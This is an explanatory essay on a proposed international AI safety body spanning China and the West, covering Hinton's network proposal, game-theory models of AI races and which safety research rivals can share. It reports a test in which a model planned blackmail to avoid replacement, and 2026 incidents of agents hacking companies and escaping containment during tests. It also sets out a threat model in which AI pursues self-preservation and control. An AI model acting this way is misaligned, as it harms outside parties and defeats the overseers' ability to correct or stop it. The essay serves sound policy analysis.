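# An international body for AI safety with China and the West: whether it can exist and what it would do

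## What did Geoffrey Hinton propose?

An international body for AI safety would bring countries together to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It would focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop most of these models, and the two governments compete over them for economic and military advantage. The body would have no say over much of the technology if either country stayed out, but including both would require rivals to cooperate on a subject that each treats as a matter of national security.

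Researchers commonly distinguish between two dangers of AI, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government can be the victim of misuse, but it can also misuse AI itself and may want to keep that option. One prominent argument for a body with both Chinese and Western members is based on this difference.

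The argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist at the University of Toronto who pioneered artificial neural networks. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible (Callaway, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). He spent about a decade at Google and left partly to speak more freely about the risks of AI.

### The Shanghai speech

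On 26 July 2025 Hinton gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's flagship AI event. It appears to have been his first visit to China, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of the conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by proposing a global AI cooperation organisation, which led a year later to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Hinton made a different proposal, which he based on an argument about the goals very capable machines will have.

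Hinton started from the expectation that AI will become more intelligent than people. Copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned directly, whereas people pass knowledge on a sentence at a time. Such systems will also increasingly work as agents, choosing their own steps towards a goal that a person gives them. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a British podcast interview released two days before the speech, Hinton explained how an agent comes to have goals that nobody gave it. A system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America can work out that it must first get to an airport, which becomes a subgoal. In Shanghai he named two subgoals that help with nearly any task, staying in operation and gaining more control. An agent has to keep running to achieve anything, and more control helps it achieve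 more, so it can adopt both subgoals without a programmer giving it a desire for power.

As evidence, Hinton cited in the interview a recent test in which a model found in an engineer's emails that he was having an affair and was about to replace it with a better system, then came up with a plan to blackmail him. Researchers had set up the situation for the test, so it supports the claim that a model can arrive at self-preservation by its own reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

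Hinton expects attempts to switch such a system off to fail. An AI more intelligent than the people in charge of the switch could talk them out of using it, and he thinks AI is already about as persuasive as a person. It might also interfere with the switch, since by then AI may be allocating the work inside data centres in ways that people do not understand. He compared humanity to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The owner can get rid of the cub or make sure that it never wants to kill anyone when it grows up. Hinton rules out getting rid of AI because it is too useful in health care, education and industry for every country to give it up. That leaves training AI not to want to take power from people, which is what he means by "benevolent" AI.

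Training gives developers less control than programming does. An engineer can change how ordinary software behaves by editing a few lines, but a neural network learns from data. Hinton compared its developers to parents, who can reward and punish a child but achieve most by setting a good example. He thought better training data would help a great deal. He also said that nobody yet knows how to make an AI benevolent, so countries that joined this effort would be sharing work on an unsolved problem.

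In the speech, Hinton proposed an international network of institutes that would study how to train AI not to want control. Each country would do the research within its own borders, on its own AI, and share the results with the others. It would not have to share its models or whatever had made them so capable. Hinton only sketched the idea and did not work out who would pay, who could join, or how a member would know that another had shared everything it found.

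Institutes of roughly this kind already existed. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though some now use "security" or "standards" in their names. Much of the work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a company's network or whether it deceives its operators when they threaten to replace it. Britain has an AI Security Institute and Canada an AI Safety Institute. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions that first appeared in February 2025 and presents itself as the counterpart to the foreign institutes. At the Shanghai conference, an official of China's National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that the coalition had government support, the first official to do so in public, according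 to Concordia AI. Hinton's network therefore had a plausible Chinese member on the day he proposed it. However, evaluations only test whether a model is dangerous, and Hinton wanted research on how to make models safe. An institute that is good at evaluations may not have the staff or computing power for that research.

Hinton also rejected a stronger option, a worldwide disarmament treaty like those of the Cold War. When Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, suggested in the podcast interview that Hinton's reasoning led to such a treaty, Hinton replied, "I don't think we can do that." Nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, he said, but AI is mostly very good, so countries will not stop developing it. Monitoring would also be much harder, because nobody could know what another country was developing without access to all its servers, and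 no country would let a visitor see everything. A network whose members work at home and send out their results avoids this problem, but each member has to trust what the others report.

### The two premises

The proposal depends on two claims, and either could be true without the other.

Hinton's premise is that countries share an interest in preventing an AI takeover. If AI systems took control from people, they would take it from the Chinese leadership as well as the American government, so a country that found a way to prevent this would want the others to have it too. His precedent is the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to prevent a nuclear war while opposing each other on almost everything else. He does not extend the premise to most misuse of AI. He expects little cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos that sway another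 country's voters, because governments do these things to one another and have no reason to give a rival their best defences. Whether governments see takeover as a common danger is open to dispute.

Hinton's separability premise is that methods for making AI benevolent can be separated from methods for making it smarter. He compared this to raising a child. Teaching a child to be kind is a different task from teaching it to be clever, and a parent could share advice about kindness without giving away anything about cleverness. If the premise holds for AI, laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco can exchange methods for making AI benevolent without weakening their positions in the race to make it smarter. If it does not, every useful exchange also helps a competitor in that race, and governments will block it however much they fear an AI takeover. Hinton asserted the premise but did not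 demonstrate it, and he could hardly have done so because the methods for benevolence have yet to be found. Some existing safety research may be easy to share and some may not, so it has to be studied case by case.

### What "a body" can mean

Hinton's network is one of several kinds of international AI body that people have called for. A research network connects laboratories that keep their own staff and secrets. A scientific panel does little research itself; its members review published work and tell governments how strong the evidence is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A standard-setter defines good practice, and companies or national regulators decide whether to follow it. An inspectorate sends people to look, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and can report a state that breaks the rules. These bodies make very different demands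 on a rival power. A Chinese institute could join a research network without letting foreigners into a data centre, but accepting an inspectorate would mean letting them in.

The talks that might lead to any of these can also be official or unofficial. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments, while unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, takes place between scientists or former officials, who can speak more freely but cannot make binding commitments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, are Track 2. IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before Hinton's speech, and he signed its closing statement on red lines, the behaviours that AI systems must not show. During the same visit he met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng,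 a vice minister of science and technology. He told Long that AI safety was a promising area for global cooperation. These meetings with Chinese officials were not official dialogue either, because Hinton represented no government. Concordia AI pointed out that the official summaries do not include the specific risks the two sides discussed.

### What he has asked for at other times

Hinton made proposals for international action both before and after the Shanghai speech. Ten months before it, he signed a much more demanding one. The signatory lists on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include him for the 2024 meetings in Beijing and Venice, and Fortune (2024) described the proposals from the Venice meeting, held that September. The scientists there wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents within its borders. In the long term, they wanted a new international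 body that would make states adopt minimum safety measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", which are warning levels set in advance. Such a body would be much closer to an inspectorate than the network Hinton proposed in July 2025.

In August 2025, at an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton was more specific about what he meant by benevolence. He said developers should try to build something like "maternal instincts" into AI, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In Shanghai he had argued only that AI should not want to take over; on this analogy, it should also want people to do well. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. The remark changed the aim of the research but added nothing about institutions. It does suggest a difficulty for an international network,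 because the members would have to agree on what an AI should care about.

Two months later, Hinton joined a call to prohibit the development of "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that more than 1,500 people had signed the open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, by the time of the article. This seems at odds with the July interview, in which Hinton saw no chance of stopping the development of AI. The two positions are compatible if one reads the letter as a demand to stop short of a certain level while ordinary AI continues. But a ban requires governments to agree on that level and find out who is approaching it, and a research network would not accomplish either task.

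Hinton's next major appeal, in October 2026, followed a series of incidents involving AI systems. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists them. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human instruction. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, Meta said that one of its models had gone onto the internet by itself and hacked another company, and Google said that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of the model's cybersecurity abilities. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the appeal, said that AI and security scientists had drafted it because models were breaking containment during tests.

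The appeal, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), appeared on 13 October with 420 signatories. Among them are many specialists in computer security and at least one scientist at a Chinese university, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua. The signatories make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should begin by "airgapping" them, that is, keeping them off the internet.
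- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that standardises good practice for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and for forms of containment that let a model reach the internet. The body should also record and track containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a failure of containment to this body, which should eventually make them public.

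Press reports made the plan sound tougher than it is. Reuters' headline was *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), and Riehl's was *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). But the letter gives the body no power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a company. The body would set standards and keep a register of accidents. Reporting would be compulsory, but the signatories do not say who would enforce this. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had recently suggested a stronger version, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models, as well as take incident reports.

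The signatories write that the incidents can be seen as evidence for the importance of alignment or as a lapse in standard security practice, and that the remedy has to cover both. They took some care not to rest their case on a theory of AI takeover. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign. Reuters reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. That is an objection to Hinton's wider outlook more than to the letter, since containment standards and accident registers are meant to reduce engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had objected more directly a few days earlier, saying that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, Europe at least has less need of a new body.

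In Shanghai, Hinton had listed cyberattacks among the matters on which countries would not cooperate, but in the letter he asked for international cooperation on models that can carry them out. The letter concerns models that attack outsiders during a test without their developers intending it. That is a loss of control, and no government gains from it. Countries therefore share an interest in the incident register, but a detailed report of how a model broke out and what it broke into could also teach a rival something about attack. The letter does not address this problem, and its recommendations do not name China or any other country.

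The proposed methods have changed too. In 2025 Hinton argued that people could not contain a superintelligent AI by force, because it would talk its way out, and that its makers had to shape what it wants. Airgaps and sandboxes (closed testing environments) are ways of containing AI by force. They make sense for the models of 2026, and the signatories call airgapping a short-term measure, but by Hinton's reasoning they would not be enough for the systems he fears most.

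In his interviews that autumn, Hinton spoke more about urgency than about institutions. In a conversation the *Guardian* published on the day of the letter, he said that people have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). He puts the risk that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called that figure unscientific. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure is a personal judgement, and Huang is right that it is not based on measurement. But the case for cooperation requires only that each government consider the risk too large to ignore, so it does not need an exact number.

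In November, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton about Anthropic in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. The company warns of the dangers of AI but builds it anyway, arguing that China might otherwise get there first. Hinton welcomed the warnings but was not convinced by the argument, and wondered whether it would be better to "try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy writes that Hinton is among those who do not want AI systems to start developing their own successors until there are sufficient regulations and safety systems.

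A country that publishes a method for making AI benevolent loses little if the others publish nothing, provided the separability premise holds. But it may lose a great deal if it slows its frontier AI while a rival carries on, so it will want to see what the rival is doing. Hinton said in July 2025 that no country would open its servers to allow this.

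## Do rival powers have a common interest in preventing an AI takeover?

Even if Hinton is right that rival governments all want to prevent an AI takeover, they may not help each other do it, because each could do better by leaving the work to the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

### A game about sharing safety results

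Suppose two rival states have each found a way to make AI safer and must decide whether to share it. If one shares its result, the rival can apply it to its own AI, which cuts the chance of a catastrophic takeover by 2 percentage points. A takeover that began in either country would reach both, and each state would lose 100, so every shared result is worth 2 to each of them. But a state that shares also loses some of its competitive edge, *e*, because the rival may learn from the result how to build more capable AI. The table shows what each state gains or loses compared with a world in which neither shares.

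| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3 each | 1 each | −1 each |
| Only one shares | sharer 1, rival 2 | sharer −1, rival 2 | sharer −3, rival 2 |
| Neither shares | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

A state that shares gains 2 and loses *e* whatever the other does, so sharing is its best choice if *e* is below 2. The states need no treaty or inspector, because each would keep sharing even if it found out that the other was holding back.

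If *e* is between 2 and 4, each state does better by withholding, again whatever the other does. With *e* at 3, a state that shared would give up 3 to gain 2. But if both withhold, each gets nothing, when each could have had 1 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects in separate cells each gain by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both kept silent. States in this position need an agreement, and since each is tempted to break it, they also need a way to catch and punish cheating.

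If *e* is above 4, sharing leaves both states worse off even if both keep the agreement, because the two results together are worth 4 to each state, which is less than *e*.

Hinton's separability premise is in effect that *e* is small for this kind of research. If he is right, a network of institutes could work with very little trust between its members.

The game assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Many scholars of international relations think that states also care about relative gains (how much they gain compared with a rival), which makes sharing harder. If a state counts each unit its rival gains as half a unit lost, then sharing a result that gives the rival 2 means subtracting 1, so the state shares only if *e* is below 1. If it counts the rival's gains in full, they cancel out its own safety benefit, and it withholds at any *e* above zero. Concern for relative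 gains makes little sense for a takeover that would leave neither government in power, but it could easily affect research on smaller accidents, which both states would survive.

### Why slowing down is harder

For a slowdown of frontier AI, *e* is much larger, because a state's military and economic position is at stake. Let *e* be 10, and let each state that slows down cut the risk by 2 points as before. Unlike in the sharing game, the lead that one state gives up passes to the other, so the two losses cancel if both slow down. Each then gains 4, leaving aside the benefits of AI that both have to wait for. If only one slows down, it loses 8 and its rival gains 12. Each state therefore prefers to race whatever the other does, and both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would do better to slow down together but each does worse by slowing down alone. A larger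 *e* strengthens the incentive to race.

Some researchers think the race is instead a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose that a slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe by 12 points, but only if both states join, since one racing state is enough to cause a catastrophe. A state that races while the other slows down gains 10, which is less than the 12 from slowing down together, so neither state wants to cheat. But a state that slows down alone still loses 10. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. Each state mainly needs assurance that the other will slow down, and punishment matters less.

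In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or loses control and dooms everyone. If its rival has paused, the state can pause too, for a payoff of zero, or keep building. Pausing is better once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The harm of losing to the rival does not appear in the formula, because a rival that has paused cannot win. But the worse it would be to lose, the surer a state must be that its rival has really paused. One reader objected that individual leaders might value victory far more than the formula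 suggests, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about this yet.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, derives a similar condition. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but imposes a cost on both countries. Suppose accelerating raises that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, and being first is worth 50 more than being second. The expected gain is then 15. If the shared cost is below 15, the countries are in a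 prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 15, it becomes stable for both to keep to the baseline pace, but a race is also stable.

The race remains stable because both countries face the danger as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival is already accelerating cannot avoid the danger by holding back, so the size of the danger no longer affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a "suicide region" in which the advantage of being first is so great that the rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. This seriously challenges Hinton's premise, because two governments can both dread an AI takeover and still race towards it if each is convinced that the other will go ahead anyway.

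Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They let two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing to make it safe. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe victory. For two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

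- If losing control costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth, both states race.
- If it costs more than about 8.9 times as much, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- Between these values, the states are in a stag hunt.

When one state is ahead, it may pause for fear of a catastrophe while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier when the winner stands to gain less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 to 2025. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter against superintelligence that Hinton signed.

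Others question whether racing serves a state's interests. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions usually used to justify an American race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would also increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They call this a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race. All these results depend on values that the researchers chose, because nobody has measured how much being first is worth to Washington or Beijing.

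### How much should rivals know about each other?

An early model of the AI race suggests that a common body can do harm by telling rival states more about each other, even though such information would seem to help states in a stag hunt. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

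The teams also differ in enmity, or how much they mind losing to a rival. Enmity ranges from zero, where a team does not care who builds a successful AI, to full, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. They found that enmity raises the danger, and extra teams usually do too. The danger falls when capability affects the result more than risk-taking does.

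They also found that teams can be safer when they know less. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities drawn from a range of 0 to 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk. When both capabilities are public, the leading team sees how close its rival is and cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

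In the model, enmity and the number of teams can matter as much as information. Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster with public information from 42 to 23 per cent. Having five teams instead of two raises the chance from 0 to 60 per cent, even if no team has any information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which supports the idea of an international body. But their model is a reason for such a body not to publish a ranking of its members' capabilities.

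The teams in this model choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a static race leaves out observation and coordination over time. In their own model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, and if this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Finding out faster does not always help, because when suspicion is moderate, it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

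Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can pause and start again. Risk arises when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research progresses. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current state of the race. At low risk, racing is the only such equilibrium. At medium risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with the safety threshold, and at high risk, racing from start to finish is no longer an equilibrium. Keeping pace becomes harder if a firm can temporarily hide its latest capabilities, since it can build a lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about companies, though their footnotes suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

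The two lines of research are partly about different kinds of information. The danger in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from knowing how close a rival is, while the benefit in the later models comes from seeing whether a rival has stopped or sped up. A body could share safety results without either kind of information. To confirm a slowdown, it would need the second kind, and would probably reveal something about how close the rivals are.

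### Do both governments believe in the danger?

In each of these games, a state responds to the catastrophe it expects. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, but in 2026 the American and Chinese leaders described those risks and benefits differently in public.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI could lead to human extinction. President Donald Trump repeatedly dismissed such fears over the following days. On 11 September, Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported that he rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity and said his priority was staying ahead of China. Two days later, he said that "negative forces" were exaggerating dangers that would not happen, according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’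 are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026). He then called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" in a social media post that The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He came closest to addressing takeover on 21 September, when he insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

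Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, took the subject more seriously. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Roussel and colleagues cite that order as evidence of rising concern among governments, but Trump's statements show that an election can reverse the trend. The heads of the leading American companies are more worried than the president. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and in September Amodei publicly called for slower development.

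Xi Jinping, China's president, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). He asked how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think, and said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. But he did not describe an AI system that resists its operators. Two days later, the state news agency, Xinhua, published a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). It mentions preventing the technology from getting out of control, but its specific examples are biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of data. Xi's speech is compatible with Hinton's fear, but it does not show that Xi shares it.

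Both men had other reasons to speak as they did. Trump was resisting calls for regulation at home, and Xi was presenting China as a responsible leader in AI governance. Chinese officials react badly when a warning comes with demands for containment. Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China but also for continued restrictions on its chip purchases. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. In the same report Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. By the reasoning of Abraham and colleagues, such a statement would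 be useful even without a formal agreement, because each government has to know that the other sees the danger.

A government can have reason to act even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. By the LessWrong post's calculation, even a 1 per cent chance of doom can make a pause worthwhile. The post also mentions that some scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the probability before the test and found that it was small. This argument does not work for a government that rules the danger out, as Trump did in September.

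In the sharing game, a government that doubts the danger will accept only a smaller loss from sharing. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a result that cuts it by 2 points removes a fifth of the risk. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent would expect the same result to remove only 0.2 points, so it would share only if *e* were below 0.2. A rival that puts the chance at 10 per cent would still share at any *e* below 2, even if it got nothing back. Cooperation on safety research can therefore begin while one side is still sceptical, which is not true of a slowdown. Much of this research takes place in universities and companies, so a sceptical government would only have to let its scientists publish, and it has little reason to stop them if publishing doesn't reduce its edge.

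## Which safety research can rivals share without helping each other compete?

Some safety results would help a rival compete more than others. American and Chinese institutes could agree on what counts as an AI incident without learning anything that would improve their models, but if one of them published a better way to train a model, the other could use it at once. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much rivals would risk by working together on four areas of research.

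### Four risks in four areas

The 22 researchers, all at Western universities and research organisations, looked for four ways in which cooperation could hurt a country:

- Joint research could advance the most capable AI anywhere. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, and others make it fit for release sooner. A country that wanted these gains for itself would have to share them.
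- It could help a rival catch up, either through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that the rival gets for the project. The country in the lead has the most to fear from this.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers have to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

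Universities already check foreign partners for military links and against sanctions lists. But few of these checks account for the specific technology involved, so Bucknall and colleagues assessed each research area separately for their four risks. Verification research is the search for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or the computers used to develop or run it. Protocols are written standards and procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

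| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

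Protocols have the lowest ratings because people who write a standard mostly set down what all of them already know, and can leave out sensitive subjects. For example, countries could agree on how well a company should protect a model against theft while each company keeps its security measures secret. The main danger is that governments and companies push for standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception, but give the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese interests largely pushed through an international body and that China then imposed on foreign companies.

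Verification research also adds little to what AI can do. A method for proving how much compute a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. The research is riskier when it involves hardware, because a partner may need detailed knowledge of the other side's chips. A partner could also hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

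Sharing infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although partners on the same cluster would have a good chance of noticing. Testing software is much less sensitive. In 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes ran a trial on two testing platforms, Inspect from Britain and Project Moonshot from Singapore.

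The ratings for evaluations matter most to Hinton's network, because evaluations are what existing AI safety institutes do best. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model in ordinary use. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into their reasoning models. Tests of biological or cyber capabilities contain expert knowledge about weapons and attacks, and anyone who wants a dangerous capability could use them to measure progress towards it. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

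Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but they did not advise against cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. Their ratings are judgements, and they did not weigh the risks against the benefits. Chinese researchers might have rated the areas differently, since a country that is behind has less reason to worry about losing a lead. Some of the risks come from building things together, whereas Hinton's institutes would work in their own countries and exchange results, which leaves fewer openings for a backdoor. More importantly, the four areas do not include the research on benevolent AI that Hinton wants countries to share.

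### Is benevolence separate from capability?

The usual counterexample to Hinton's separability premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published an early version in 2017. They wanted a way to teach a machine goals that are hard to write down.

After its initial training, a language model only predicts how a text continues. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several of the model's answers. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

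In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained with the method, called InstructGPT, with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful. But people also found it far more useful, and preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT.

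If OpenAI had shared RLHF with a rival as pure safety research, it would have given away much of what made ChatGPT a product. A competitor cares about how useful a model is, whatever the source of the improvement. One can still defend Hinton's comparison with a child, because RLHF is closer to teaching manners than cleverness. It taught the model to do what people ask with the knowledge it already had, but added little new knowledge and slightly lowered some scores on standard academic tests. It also did not make models benevolent, since users can still talk them into breaking their rules.

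A method that made AI benevolent would probably have a similar effect. Companies and armies hesitate to give agents important work partly because they cannot trust them. A country that solved this problem could use agents much more widely, even if the agents were no more intelligent.

*Safetywashing* (2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. The researchers gave each of several dozen chat models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. More capable models did better on many of these benchmarks. Results on truthfulness and knowledge of ethics rose closely with capability. Results on bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) followed capability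 much less, and more capable models were more dangerous in one respect, because they had more knowledge useful for making weapons.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, an institute that reports a higher score may only have built a more capable model. The correlation does not prove that safety research makes models more capable, because a test of ethics may simply contain hard questions that a better model understands. A network could ask its members to show that a method improves safety in models of equal capability, which would help it decide what is worth exchanging. A low correlation would not be enough to decide this, because a poor benchmark can have one too.

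Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests frontier models, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Models became much more capable over this period, so they do not seem to become benevolent just by getting smarter. This does not support Hinton's premise, though, because that premise is about how safety work affects capability.

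However, sharing can make sense even where the premise fails. In the sharing game, a result that cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points was worth giving away if the state valued its lost competitive edge at less than 2 points. For a method that cut the risk by 10 points, that limit would rise to 10. The research that is hardest to separate from capability may also be the research most worth sharing, provided that it works and the government believes in the danger.

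### From warning signs to model weights

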